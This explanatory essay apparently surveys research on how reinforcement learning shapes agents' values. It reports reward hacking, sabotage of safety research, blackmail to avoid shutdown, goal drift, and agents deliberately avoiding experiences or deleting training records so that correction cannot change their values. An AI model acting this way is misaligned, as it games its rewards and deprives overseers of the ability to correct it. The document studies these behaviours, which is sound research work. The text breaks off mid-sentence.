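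Suppose a trainer rewards a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. If the robot does this half the time, and the step size and reward are both 1 with no baseline, one success raises that probability from 50 to 62 per cent. The robot may eventually learn that the button causes such changes. But if it has never pressed the button itself, it has never been rewarded for doing so, so training has only strengthened tendencies that concern rubbish.

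Turner argues, in reply to a common objection, that training selects for whatever always accompanies reward as strongly as it selects for getting a lot of reward. If the goal is the only red object in sight, training also selects for reaching red objects. The theorems that guarantee the best policy don't apply to real agents, because real agents don't keep trying every action. Current values therefore matter a great deal, since an agent with no interest in the button won't gather the experience that would make it interested.

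The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in the discussion of the post. He expects training to favour, over time, agents that do whatever they expect to be rewarded for over agents that try to complete the task, because the former will tend to earn more reward. He argued that too little exploration could leave an agent caring about the task only if reward and task matched perfectly in practice. Steven Byrnes replied that they need to match only in the first few examples. The agent might learn to value the task from those examples and, if it is capable enough by then, avoid situations where reward and task differ.

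Lukas Finnveden's comment comes closest to settling this. He finds Byrnes's account plausible if reward and task nearly always agree and differ only in drastic cases, such as the agent seizing control of the reward, but less plausible if they differ slightly all the time. An agent that learns from human ratings could almost always get slightly higher ratings by working out what the rater will like. This small advantage can grow over many rounds of training, as with the answers that begin with praise.

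Wei Dai, another commenter, described how an agent might discover reward through curiosity. Suppose the agent receives its reward as an input, notices that this number varies with its behaviour, and considers raising it on purpose. At first it may decide not to, but a small change to its weights would reverse the decision and bring more reward. The disagreement over this was again about exploration, here of thoughts rather than rooms. Quintin Pope objected that training can't find the change unless the agent sometimes tries the other answer, while others thought that it might.

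Richard Ngo raised a different difficulty. If reward is useful for many of an agent's aims, the agent will probably learn to pursue it as a means, and the line between means and ends isn't sharp, at least in people. Evan Hubinger thought that most alignment researchers already knew a specified reward need not become an agent's goal. Turner replied that many still reasoned as if they didn't know this.

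Turner has since narrowed his claim twice. He originally wrote that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. In November 2022 he withdrew this as not true in general, and wrote that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. The correction makes sense, because a gradient step adjusts any weight whose change would make the action more likely, including weights that had made it less likely. In September 2023 he added that the post is about model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO. An agent like MuZero, by contrast, compares actions during search by the reward and value that its model predicts, and in that sense it does seek predicted reward.

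Language models may be becoming another exception. They learn about reward and reinforcement learning from text before their own reinforcement learning begins, so they can already reason about what will be rewarded, and training can strengthen that reasoning when it leads to reward. Turner had not analysed this case in 2022, and in 2025 he acknowledged that training on human feedback may well strengthen such reasoning. His argument still shows that reward-seeking isn't automatic. Whether it develops depends on the agent's starting point and on whether reward and success at the task ever diverge in its experience.

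### Goals that the data could not separate

In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed that an agent can learn an unintended goal when its experience doesn't distinguish that goal from the intended one. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation.

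Every successful run in training reached both the coin and the end of the level. The two goals therefore matched the rewards equally well, and more levels of the same kind would not have favoured either. The network learned the easier one. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often.

In one test, an agent had to collect keys to open chests, and only the chests brought reward. It trained in mazes where keys were scarce. In mazes with plenty of keys, it tended to collect far more than it could use, because it had come to pursue keys for their own sake and not just as a means to reward.

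The agent's ranking was presumably the same in the last training level and the first test level, so the test revealed the ranking and is not evidence of value drift. The experiment also covers only one step of the loop, from data to values. The researchers built the levels, so the agent could not have found a coin in an unusual place by exploring during training. But an agent that chooses its own experience can create the same ambiguity for itself. Once the cup robot goes only to the kitchen, for example, every cup it records is in the kitchen.

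### Shard theory and the baby's juice

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed an account of how values form when a learner does influence its own experience. According to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner then worked, they analyse human values as "shards", which are influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts. Reinforcement forms these shards. For example, if a person enjoys seeing a friend smile, the thoughts that led to the smile become more likely, and a lasting shard that favours friendship begins to form.

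In Pope and Turner's main example, a baby gets juice in its mouth by chance, and the sugar triggers reward. The brain then strengthens whatever the baby was just doing, such as reaching for the bright pouch in front of it. The next time the baby sees a pouch, it is more likely to reach for one. Later it learns to crawl to where the juice was, and then to cry for someone to bring it. Each success extends the baby's liking for juice to more situations. It also gives the baby more experiences with juice, which form its next habits.

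Chance early choices can create lasting preferences between equally rewarding options. Suppose a child repeatedly chooses between juice and a toy that are equally rewarding. The child's liking for each starts at 1 and rises by 1 whenever the child chooses it, and the probability of each choice is proportional to that liking. If the child chooses juice first, the probability of choosing juice rises from 50 to 67 per cent. The hundredth choice changes the probability by less than one percentage point. In the long run, the child's share of juice choices is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, so a thousand identical children would end up with preferences ranging from almost always juice to almost always the toy. A child who chooses juice first has a 75 per cent chance of choosing it more often than the toy in the long run.

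Real likings also fade over time and weaken when satisfied, so this exaggerates the effect. But it illustrates shard theory's most distinctive prediction, that the order of experiences matters and early ones matter most. The theory also predicts that an agent will have several values, each active in only some situations, and that simple agents will pick up many rough stand-ins for reward. *Shard Theory: An Overview* describes two rival views: that an agent learns a single stand-in chosen more or less at random, or that it always seeks reinforcement itself. It adds that agents may avoid experiences that would strengthen a value they oppose.

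Some evidence suggests that one network can hold several values. In 2023 Ulisse Mini and colleagues, including Turner, examined an agent from Langosco's project that had learned to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. In new mazes, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the layout. The researchers found eleven channels in the network that tracked the position of the cheese, and they could partly redirect the agent by changing them. These results fit shard theory better than either rival. They don't test the claim about early likings, though, because the researchers studied a network that was already trained and didn't vary the order of its experience.

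*Shard Theory: An Overview* discusses weaknesses in the theory. People get better with age at recognizing their past mistakes, sometimes long after the event and without any new punishment. But in the theory, crude, inborn machinery determines what reinforcement strengthens, and this machinery shouldn't improve as a person becomes wiser. The overview states that such gaps might prove the theory false.

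Geoffrey Miller argued in *The heritability of human values* (2022) that many values are strongly heritable, which is a difficulty for the theory that values form from simple rewards and experience. Turner replies that mathematical ability is heritable too, although evolution presumably didn't write mathematics into the genome. Genes could adjust how the brain learns without specifying what it will value. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute. Christiano doubts that humans are good evidence for the theory, because fear of death and the wish for one's children to succeed don't seem to him to come from reinforcement alone.

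Nate Soares objects that making an agent more capable may also give it new values. Training focused only on diamonds, for example, produces a simple robot that steers towards them. To make it intelligent, developers have to reward it for solving many other kinds of problem, and those rewards may create values that have little to do with diamonds. Shard theory is a promising way to study which values a network will end up with, but it does not yet have a formula that predicts them from the network's training history.

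### How a world model limits what an agent can value

In the juice example, sugar on the tongue triggers the reward, but the baby comes to seek juice. It can do so only because it has learned to recognise juice. *Shard Theory: An Overview* says more generally that no shard can respond to a concept that the network doesn't represent anywhere. An agent's world model therefore influences its values as well as being influenced by them.

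Write m(x) for the agent's internal description of a situation x. If its values depend only on this description, and m(x) = m(y), then

U(m(x)) = U(m(y))

whatever U is. A robot whose camera can't distinguish china cups from paper ones cannot prefer china, however often its owner rewards it for china. It will get the reward some of the time and settle on a liking for cups in general.

An agent's values can stay narrow because they shape the model that limits what it can come to value. In the earlier example, the robot's model ignores whether the kitchen radio is playing music or news because the difference doesn't affect the number of cups, which is all the robot currently values. The robot can't begin to favour the news until its model changes, and while only cups matter to it, it has no reason to change the model. An agent that models more than its current aims require has more room for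 new values. Curiosity can have the same effect, since it leads the agent to things it has no use for yet.

Shards may also use different concepts. If they share their feature detectors, the agent has one world model, and any value can draw on all of it. Otherwise, a value may respond to a distinction that doesn't affect the agent's other decisions.

Unlike the robot, a language model has already learned from human text what a loyal assistant, a cheat and a saboteur are. Training it on a few thousand examples of behaviour can therefore lead it to adopt one of these characters as a whole, which changes how it acts in situations very different from the examples.

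### Learning to cheat and what it changed

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported such a case in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025). Reward hacking means earning reward in a way the designers didn't intend, for example by writing code that makes a test end early and report success. The researchers told a model about such tricks, in most runs by adding documents to its training text. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks where the tricks could work.

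The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At the same point in training, other kinds of misbehaviour rose sharply, although nobody had rewarded them. The model cooperated with malicious requests and reasoned about hiding its aims. When they had it work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it acted as an agent.

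The researchers then changed one line of the model's training instructions to say that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but its broader misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Researchers call this inoculation prompting.

The actions and rewards were almost the same in both versions, but the effects on the model's values were very different. Reward making the rewarded action more likely can't explain this difference. It seems to come from what the action means in context. Cheating against the wishes of the people who set the task fits the character of a saboteur, while cheating with their permission is closer to following a request. So the model's understanding of its situation helped determine what it came to value.

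The improvement may be smaller than it seems. A model trained with a special instruction but tested without it may have learned to behave badly only when the context resembles its training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide broad misalignment behind such triggers.

MacDiarmid's experiment comes closer to the whole loop than CoinRun does. The model trained on its own attempts, so the more it cheated, the more of its experience consisted of cheating. But the researchers chose the tasks and gave the model the idea for the tricks. They also didn't compare models that started with different values, so the experiment doesn't show how values affect which tricks a model discovers.

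### Training on reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to improve a model's values. They worked mostly with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which they tested in fictional dilemmas where an AI system could reach its goal or avoid a shutdown by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. The table shows how often, on average, Sonnet 4 did one of these things after different kinds of extra training.

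| Extra training | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar temptations, with more reasoning about ethics in the replies | About 3% |
| The same method with 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users who face dilemmas | About 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewriting | 19% |

In the advice data, the user has the dilemma and the model only discusses it, so this data resembles the test much less than the first three kinds do. Training on it still worked as well as training on the largest set of temptations, with one twenty-eighth of the text. It also gave the best overall result on a separate, broader audit, whereas training on temptations like those in the test had little effect outside those situations. Most of the improvement came from the final step, in which Claude revised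 each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. This training reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through further reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

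Their explanation complicates the definition of value drift. They think the original model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AI systems in such stories usually do. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If they are right, the training stories changed what the model expects an AI to do. In a person, that would be a change in beliefs about others, but a model that acts by continuing a character is also disposed to do what it expects the character to do, so P and U can't be cleanly separated. Still, the training didn't fully merge the two, since the models gave somewhat different answers about what Claude believes and what they themselves believe.

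Claude wrote the advice and its revisions, but the researchers set the subject and the standard, and the model didn't choose its experience by what it valued. The results therefore concern how data affect values. They also cover a limited set of scenarios, and a good score on those can mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on temptations like the ones in the test, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. Kutasov and colleagues found some data that generalise well after trying others that don't, and some of the differences surprised them.

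### Drift within a single conversation

An agent's goals can shift even without training. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, had four models manage a simulated share portfolio. The instructions gave each agent a goal, such as keeping the portfolio companies' emissions low. Each agent then received news articles and emails from its colleagues that favoured a competing goal, such as profit, but no instruction to switch.

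The researchers compared each run with one that had no such pressure:

drift = share of budget spent on the goal without pressure − share spent on it with pressure

An agent that puts 80 per cent of its budget into suitable shares without pressure and 60 per cent under pressure has a drift score of 0.2. Negative results count as zero. When the goal was stated plainly, the scores were 0.25 to 0.37 for a goal of low emissions and 0.51 to 0.93 for a goal of profit. Telling the agent that this was its only goal reduced the drift significantly in every case. With that instruction, the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens. All four models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current agents.

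It isn't clear that these agents' values changed. An email from an unhappy investor is also evidence about what the fund wants, so an agent might reasonably conclude that its instructions were out of date. A second experiment is harder to explain this way. The agent's instructions were to pursue a temporary goal first, as a means to its main one, and then switch back. The longer it had pursued the temporary goal, the more it drifted from the main goal afterwards. It kept pursuing the temporary goal when that no longer served the main one, much as the CoinRun team's agent collected more keys than it needed.

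Arike and colleagues found that drift accompanied a growing tendency to continue patterns as the context became longer. That would make the agent's own past trades part of the cause, in a loop where actions fill the context and the context influences the next actions. But the agents didn't choose the temporary goal, and the researchers used prompts and repeated sampling to ensure that each agent had more than 95 per cent of its portfolio in shares that suited that goal before the switch. A new conversation with the original instructions would remove any drift the context had caused, unless the agent had written its new aim into notes that it would read again.

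## Would an agent avoid experience that would change its values?

In the share-trading experiment, the researchers chose the temporary goal that the agents drifted towards. An agent that could predict such a change might try to prevent it, as people do when they refuse an addictive drug that they expect to enjoy. Its current values would then shape its later values by leading it to avoid some experiences.

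### The argument for avoidance

Steven Byrnes made this argument in the 2022 discussion of *Reward is not the optimization target*, and Turner used a version of it in a reply to Paul Christiano. It has five premises:

1. The agent values something other than reward.
2. It foresees that a certain experience would change what it values.
3. It judges the future by the values it has now.
4. It can steer clear of the experience.
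5. Training doesn't supply the experience in some other way.

If all five hold, the agent avoids the experience and keeps its values. It is judging a possible change to itself by the values it has before the change, which is called current-utility optimisation. The result is value lock-in, in which an agent's values stop changing because it never meets, or never learns from, the experience that would change them.

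In Turner's example, an agent has earned 1 point of reward for each raspberry and has come to value raspberries. A maze now contains a blueberry worth 100 points. If the agent gets the blueberry, training will make it seek blueberries, and it will collect fewer raspberries from then on. If it would collect one raspberry a day for 100 days by staying out of the maze, but none after going in, then staying out is worth 100 raspberries to it and going in is worth none, so it stays out. The 100 points don't affect its choice, because the agent doesn't value points.

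Turner argues that an agent could avoid such experience despite theorems guaranteeing that some learning methods find the policy with the most reward. He replies that such a guarantee would also force a learner to become a drug addict. If there were an extremely rewarding drug on the other side of the world, value iteration, which repeatedly recalculates each state's value from the values of neighbouring states, would pass the drug's value back one state at a time until it reached the agent's present state, and the agent would set off to get the drug. But agents that learn from experience have such a guarantee only if they keep trying everything, and Turner points out that a real agent that did this would soon kill itself. Byrnes adds that designers will presumably build agents that can foresee the result of dropping an anvil on their own heads and decide against it, an ability that would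 also let them decide against cocaine.

### How reliable the avoidance has to be

Let p be the probability that the agent enters the maze in one episode, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) as in the earlier policy-gradient example. If it gets 100 points in the maze and 1 point outside, training changes θ on average by

step size × 99 × p(1 − p)

This is zero when p is zero, however large the reward in the maze, and Turner's argument depends on this fact.

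Under a policy of this kind, though, the probability of entering the maze never quite reaches zero. Suppose p is 0.001, the step size is 0.1 and the baseline is the usual reward of 1. A single visit then raises θ by 9.9 and the probability of entering the maze from 0.1 to 95 per cent. Over 1,000 episodes, the agent has a 63 per cent chance of making at least one such visit. That chance falls below 1 per cent only if p is below about one in 100,000. Real training methods usually rescale rewards and limit the size of each update, so one visit would rarely have this much effect, but an agent that mostly avoids the maze can still be changed by it.

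An agent can more easily avoid an experience that would change its values if reaching it takes many steps. One commenter wrote a story, which Turner edited and approved, about an agent that has learned to be honest and then realises that tricking people would earn it more approval. Deception takes many steps, so random actions are unlikely to lead to it. A cleverer exploration method would choose actions that look promising according to the agent's own value estimates, which are very low for deception.

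Daniel Filan doubted this story, because training in a complicated environment should also reward a general habit of trying new things in case they are good. That habit would push the agent towards whatever earns the most reward among the things it knows how to reach. Turner replied that the habit would probably become more selective over time, so that the agent tried new things unless they were obviously going to change its values for the worse. People probably find it unpleasant to notice that their values have changed for the worse, which would discourage similar experiments. Turner wasn't confident that this carries over to AI, and the blueberry example suggests it might not. Training gives the agent 100 points for the experience that changes its values, so the habit of trying new things becomes stronger unless something else punishes the change.

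### When the temptation is everywhere

Most people can avoid drugs fairly easily because drugs are distinct from the rest of life. Lukas Finnveden objects that reward may differ slightly from what the agent values in almost every situation. This objection is serious because the agent would then have no distinct thing to avoid. Suppose an assistant values accurate answers, but human raters give slightly higher marks to answers that also flatter the user. To avoid reinforcing flattery, the assistant would have to leave it out of every answer. If 1 per cent of its answers flatter by chance, 10,000 answers will include about 100 that do. Flattery also comes in degrees, so training can favour the slightly warmer of two honest answers.

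Byrnes replied that a slightly higher reward doesn't always win, because other parts of training can favour a different policy. One of these is regularisation, which discourages certain changes to a model. For example, developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. If the penalty is the KL divergence between the new policy and the original, multiplied by a weight w, then the best policy under this objective satisfies

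new odds = old odds × e^(d/w)

where d is the extra reward for a flattering answer. Say d is 0.1 and a tenth of the original answers flatter the user.

| Weight of the penalty (w) | Final share of flattering answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 23% |
| 0.02 | 94% |

A strong penalty can therefore preserve most of an agent's values even when the agent can't avoid the temptation. But the developers set the penalty, so the agent can't use it to protect itself. Finnveden's objection still seems right for agents that learn from human ratings, unless the penalty is strong or the ratings are very accurate.

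### Data the agent did not choose and changes it cannot foresee

Turner accepted in the discussion that an agent forced to seize control of its own reward would come to seek it, and said the argument was mainly about exploration. This is a large concession, because developers choose much of what today's models learn from. Whatever the agent does in the maze, they can train it to imitate recordings of someone else collecting blueberries. They can also start every episode next to the blueberry. Kutasov and colleagues changed Claude models' behaviour with advice and stories they had chosen, which the models could not have avoided by exploring differently. An agent has more control over what it learns from if it keeps learning after release and decides where to go.

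Even an agent with full control over its experience has to know which experiences to avoid. An agent in the position of the student models that came to like owls after training on lists of numbers would have had no reason to refuse the lists. Learning to cheat on coding tasks also made a model more willing to sabotage safety research, an effect that is hard to predict from the tasks alone.

Some changes are easier to foresee. Turner pointed out that people noticed that indulging a vice leads to more of it long before they knew anything about reward circuits in the brain. An agent could likewise notice that it tends to do more often whatever it does for reward. With this rough rule, it could foresee that the blueberry would change its values, but not that the lists of numbers would.

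### Agents that plan for reward

Another commenter, jacob_cannell, found the agent in Turner's example implausible. To predict that the blueberry would change it, the agent must predict a large reward, and a sensible planner that predicts a large reward will seek it. jacob_cannell was willing to bet that EfficientZero, a successor to MuZero that needs much less experience, would take the blueberry.

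Someone replied that an agent's decisions may follow its learned value estimates, which can differ from the reward it predicts. jacob_cannell answered that EfficientZero corrects its value estimates whenever its planning finds a plan with a higher predicted reward, and that it would never improve at anything if it didn't learn from such plans.

This argument is convincing for EfficientZero, which ranks plans by predicted reward and value, so the premise that the agent values something else is false. It doesn't rule out an agent that predicts its reward like any other fact about the world and ranks plans by something different. A person can expect a drug to be extremely pleasant and still turn it down. Whether a trained agent would resemble EfficientZero or this person depends on its design, and nobody in the discussion had tested this.

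### Caring about what happens afterwards

An agent may foresee the change and not mind it. Suppose five extra raspberries grow on the path to the blueberry, and the agent can't collect them without also getting the blueberry. Otherwise it collects one raspberry a day. Let q be the probability, in the agent's estimate, that the trip would permanently end its interest in raspberries, and let γ be its discount factor per day. The raspberries it would collect from tomorrow onwards are worth γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ) today. By its current values, it should stay away only if

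q × γ/(1 − γ) > 5

If the agent is certain that going in would change its values, it stays away when γ = 0.9, because the future raspberries are worth 9. It goes in when γ = 0.8, because they are worth only 4. When γ = 0.99 they are worth 99, so it stays away if it thinks the chance of changing is above about 5 per cent. An agent that cares only about its present task, such as answering one question well, has no reason to protect its future values.

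An agent's current values can even favour the change. If it values being open to correction by its developers, and they want it to like blueberries, then its current values give it a reason to enter the maze. So an agent that optimises its current utility will avoid the experience only when its current values don't already endorse the change.

### When a raspberry lover should take the blueberry

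One commenter noted that Byrnes's argument seems to conflict with *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Byrnes's argument predicts that an agent that likes raspberries will avoid the blueberry to protect its values. The paper seems to predict that the same agent will take the blueberry for the same reason. Byrnes answered that the two arguments are about different kinds of training.

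Byrnes was thinking of an agent that learns throughout its life, as people do. Each reward strengthens the motives behind what the agent has just done. If it takes the blueberry, its interest in blueberries grows at the expense of its interest in raspberries, so it should avoid the blueberry.

Now suppose the developers run ten different policies for a day, keep the one with the highest reward, and replace the other nine with copies of it. A raspberry lover that stays out of the maze scores 1 point, and the developers delete it if any other policy gets the blueberry. If it is the only one to take the blueberry, it scores 100 points, and the next day all ten policies are copies of it. Copying doesn't change the weights, so all ten still like raspberries, and they can collect ten raspberries a day once the selection is over. Byrnes compared this kind of training to evolution, in which an animal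 with a gene for liking raspberries spreads that liking by having many descendants.

Protecting the same values requires opposite actions in the two cases. Another commenter argued more generally that if training selects whole policies, an agent should get as much reward as possible. If training strengthens particular parts of a policy, the agent should earn reward only for things it values, even if its total reward is lower. The commenter also suggested, half-seriously, telling an agent which kind of training each episode uses. If it consistently earned more reward in the episodes that select whole policies, it would probably be reasoning about its own training.

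Gradient training doesn't clearly match either case. If the agent takes the blueberry as part of a plan to protect raspberries, training might strengthen that plan, a simple liking for blueberries, or both. The cheating experiment suggests that what training strengthens can depend on context, since cheating with permission changed a model's broader behaviour much less than cheating without it. But the permission came from the researchers, so we can't tell from the result whether an agent's private reason would have the same effect.

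### When training rewards an agent for shaping its own data

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied the related question of when training leads a learner to change its own future data. Their main example is a news recommender scored on how well it predicts users' clicks. It can improve its score by predicting better or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict.

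The paper defines an incentive for a behaviour as present if the behaviour would improve the learner's score. The incentive is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and experience, would learn the behaviour more often than by chance, and hidden otherwise. A learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. An incentive can therefore be present for years without any effect, then be revealed when developers change the training method.

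In one test, a learner guesses two random numbers at each step. Both average zero, so zero is the best guess for each. However, guessing more than 0.5 for one number removes the randomness from the other at the next step. If both numbers have a variance of 1, guessing zero for both gives an average total squared error of 2 per step. Guessing just over 0.5 for one number adds about 0.25 to its error but removes the other number's error of 1 at the next step, so the average total falls to about 1.25.

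An ordinary learner doesn't discover this, because it adjusts each guess to reduce the present error, which always moves the guess towards zero. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which works much like the selection among ten policies. It trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth. Learners whose guesses happen to be above 0.5 have lower errors later, so the selection copies them. The ordinary learners passed the test because they didn't use the trick, but population-based training often led to high failure rates.

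Another test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward now but raises it in the next round. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so the agent should maximize only the present round's reward and always defect. Population-based training could still produce agents that cooperated with their future selves, and Q-learning, which has no outer loop selecting among agents, sometimes did too. Developers therefore can't rely on a discount factor of zero to remove an agent's reason to protect its later values.

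In a simulation of news recommendation, population-based training also made users' interests change earlier, faster and further. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent such effects by moving the learners between copies of the environment at every step, so that no learner would benefit from its own changes. This worked in the two simple tests but not in the news simulation.

The learners in these tests change their data to get a better score, whereas the raspberry lover gives up 99 points to keep its data the same. Training that scores it on total reward gives it no incentive to make that sacrifice. But training could favour avoidance if it scored agents later and on a different measure. Suppose developers let ten agents roam freely for 30 days, then keep only the one that collects the most raspberries on the last day. Agents that tried the blueberry early will have lost interest in raspberries,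 so the winner will probably be one that never entered the maze, even if none of the agents foresaw what the blueberry would do.

The paper also distinguishes an algorithm that has no incentive to change its users' preferences from one that has an incentive to preserve them. Krueger and colleagues often prefer the algorithm with no incentive to change preferences, since people should be free to change their minds when they hear a good argument. The same distinction applies to an agent's own values. An agent with no incentive to change or preserve its values wouldn't seek out experiences that change them, but it also wouldn't resist a correction.

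### Avoidance by habit

An agent can avoid an experience without planning to. The cup robot doesn't know that the cellar could change its values, but it has never entered the cellar, so it has never learned to like anything there. In the discussion, Richard Ngo made the general point that incomplete exploration can leave an agent with goals other than reward, even without deliberate avoidance.

Habit and foresight can produce the same behaviour, but we could distinguish them with an experiment. Suppose we convince the raspberry lover that its weights are frozen for the day, and put five raspberries next to the blueberry. If it was staying away to protect its values, it no longer has a reason to, so it should go in. If it was staying away out of habit, it will probably continue to. We could also tell it that a path it uses every day will change its values from now on. Only an agent with foresight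 should start avoiding the path.

If an agent avoids an experience only out of habit, developers who want to change the agent later can usually get around the habit easily by putting the agent in the maze and letting it learn. An agent that understands what they are doing may look for another way to keep its values. Quintin Pope remarked that an AI would probably want to control its reward button even if it didn't care about reward, to stop anyone from using the button to give it values it wouldn't endorse.

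There is far more evidence that agents avoid such experience out of habit than that they do so deliberately. The learning traps described earlier need no foresight, and they occur in simple learners, language-model agents and people. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence for deliberate avoidance. It found that language models can be trained to hold back exploration and so affect what further training teaches them. This is a step short of an agent doing so on its own initiative to protect values it acquired in ordinary training.

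An agent can't protect its values until it can predict what would change them. Turner therefore suggests keeping the reward button away from an agent until it understands how pressing the button would change it, much as parents keep drugs away from small children. This could prevent an early accident from turning the agent into a reward seeker, but it would also protect whatever values the agent had by then, including bad ones. Byrnes would be glad if agents could permanently avoid becoming reward seekers, but was very unhappy that they might lock in their values before those values were exactly what the programmers wanted.

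### Whether current values are the right judge

Whether an agent should judge the change by its current values is a separate question from what it would do, and philosophers have discussed it mainly in relation to people. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul considers choices such as having a first child. Becoming a parent can teach people what being a parent is like, which they couldn't have known before, and it can also change what they care about most.

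Paul argues that people can't decide whether to become parents in the usual way, by multiplying the probability of each outcome by its value to them and adding up the results. They can't know how much they would value life as a parent until they have lived it, and by then their preferences may have changed. They can't justify deciding against parenthood this way either, because that would require knowing the same value. Paul suggests that they can instead choose according to whether they want to find out what the new life and the new preferences would be like.

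The raspberry lover avoids half of this problem. It cares only about how many raspberries it collects, so it doesn't need to know what blueberries taste like. An agent that valued pleasant tastes would need to know, and it couldn't work out what it was giving up by avoiding blueberries. Both agents still face the other half of the problem, which is that the experience would change their values. That is why the values they have before the change should count for more than the values they would have after it.

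Richard Pettigrew replies in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that people can still evaluate such choices by weighting the values of both their present and future selves. Suppose the raspberry lover would collect either 100 raspberries or, if it changed, 100 blueberries, and it gives its current values a weight of w and its later values a weight of 1 − w. If it stays out, it will still like raspberries, so staying out is worth 100 by both sets of values. If it goes in, the blueberries are worth nothing by its current values. If its later self would value each blueberry as much as it now values a raspberry, going in is worth 100(1 − w), so it should stay out if its current values have any weight. If its later self would value each blueberry three times as much, going in is worth 300(1 − w), so it should go in if w is less than two thirds.

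The calculation needs a common scale for the two selves' values, and it is unclear where the figure of three would come from. The calculation could also favor taking an addictive drug, because a future addict might value the drug more than the person now values anything. To justify refusing, the person has to give that future self very little weight. But people have to choose the weights before they change, and their current values will probably influence that choice.

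## Letting current values decide which experience to learn from

An agent can keep its values without avoiding every experience that might change them. If it controls its own training, it can have such an experience and leave it out of its training data. The raspberry lover, for example, could take the blueberry and delete the record before training changed its weights. Researchers have built a similar filter, though their aim was to stop agents from exploiting mistakes in their rewards.

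### Judging the future by present values

Suppose an agent's reward function, the rule that turns states into rewards, can change over time. Write Rₜ for the function at time t and sₜ for the state. An agent that maximises whatever reward arrives tries to make this total as large as possible:

R₁(s₁) + R₂(s₂) + R₃(s₃) + …

An agent that optimises its current utility applies the function it has now, R₀, to the whole future:

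R₀(s₁) + R₀(s₂) + R₀(s₃) + …

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) shows that an agent can have a reason to rewrite its reward function if it totals future rewards using whatever reward function it has at each step. If it uses its current reward function for the whole total, then under certain assumptions it can only have a reason to preserve that function.

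An earlier paper, *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016), describes an agent that plays chess through a faulty text interface. The agent can type a command that permanently sets its utility to 1, whatever happens on the board. Suppose it would win 50 of its next 100 games without the command and none with it, because it would have no reason to play well. Playing on is then worth 50 points. The command is worth 100 points if the agent uses the utility function it would have afterwards, but nothing if it uses its present one.

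Judging by present values isn't enough, though. The agent must also foresee how the change would affect its later actions.

| Agent | Judges the future by | Foresees its own changed behaviour | What it does about the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have | Makes no difference | Types it |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | No | Is indifferent, so it may type it by accident |
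| Realistic | Its present utility function | Yes | Leaves it alone |

The ignorant agent expects to go on playing well after typing the command, so it sees no downside to typing it. Everitt and Filan's team prove that if a realistic agent starts out choosing the best actions according to its original utility function, it will only change itself in ways that keep its actions equally good by that function.

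In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is useful by its current utility function. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proved that an agent that changes itself only for a strict gain will never change its utility function. A new function could bring a gain only by leading to better later actions, but the agent already plans to take the actions that are best by its current function. The proof assumes that the environment can't read or alter the agent's program.

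*Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) considers an environment that can read the agent's code. It introduces the Simpleton Gambit, which LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* defines as an offer of extremely high reward to an agent if it makes itself unable to do anything but a default action. If the raspberry lover expects 100 raspberries from an ordinary life and someone offers it 1,000 to become a simpleton, its present values favour accepting. Current-utility optimisation therefore doesn't always preserve an agent's values. An agent that wrongly believes it has received such an offer could also make itself a simpleton for nothing and be unable to undo the decision.

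### A filter on single experiences

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) turned this theory into an algorithm that runs on ordinary reinforcement learners. Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL) selects which new experiences enter an agent's replay buffer. Each experience records one situation, the action, the reward and the next situation.

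Two networks stand for the agent's current values: its value estimate and a reward model, which predicts the immediate reward for any action in any situation. Both first train on early data that contain no reward hacking. After that, the procedure is as follows:

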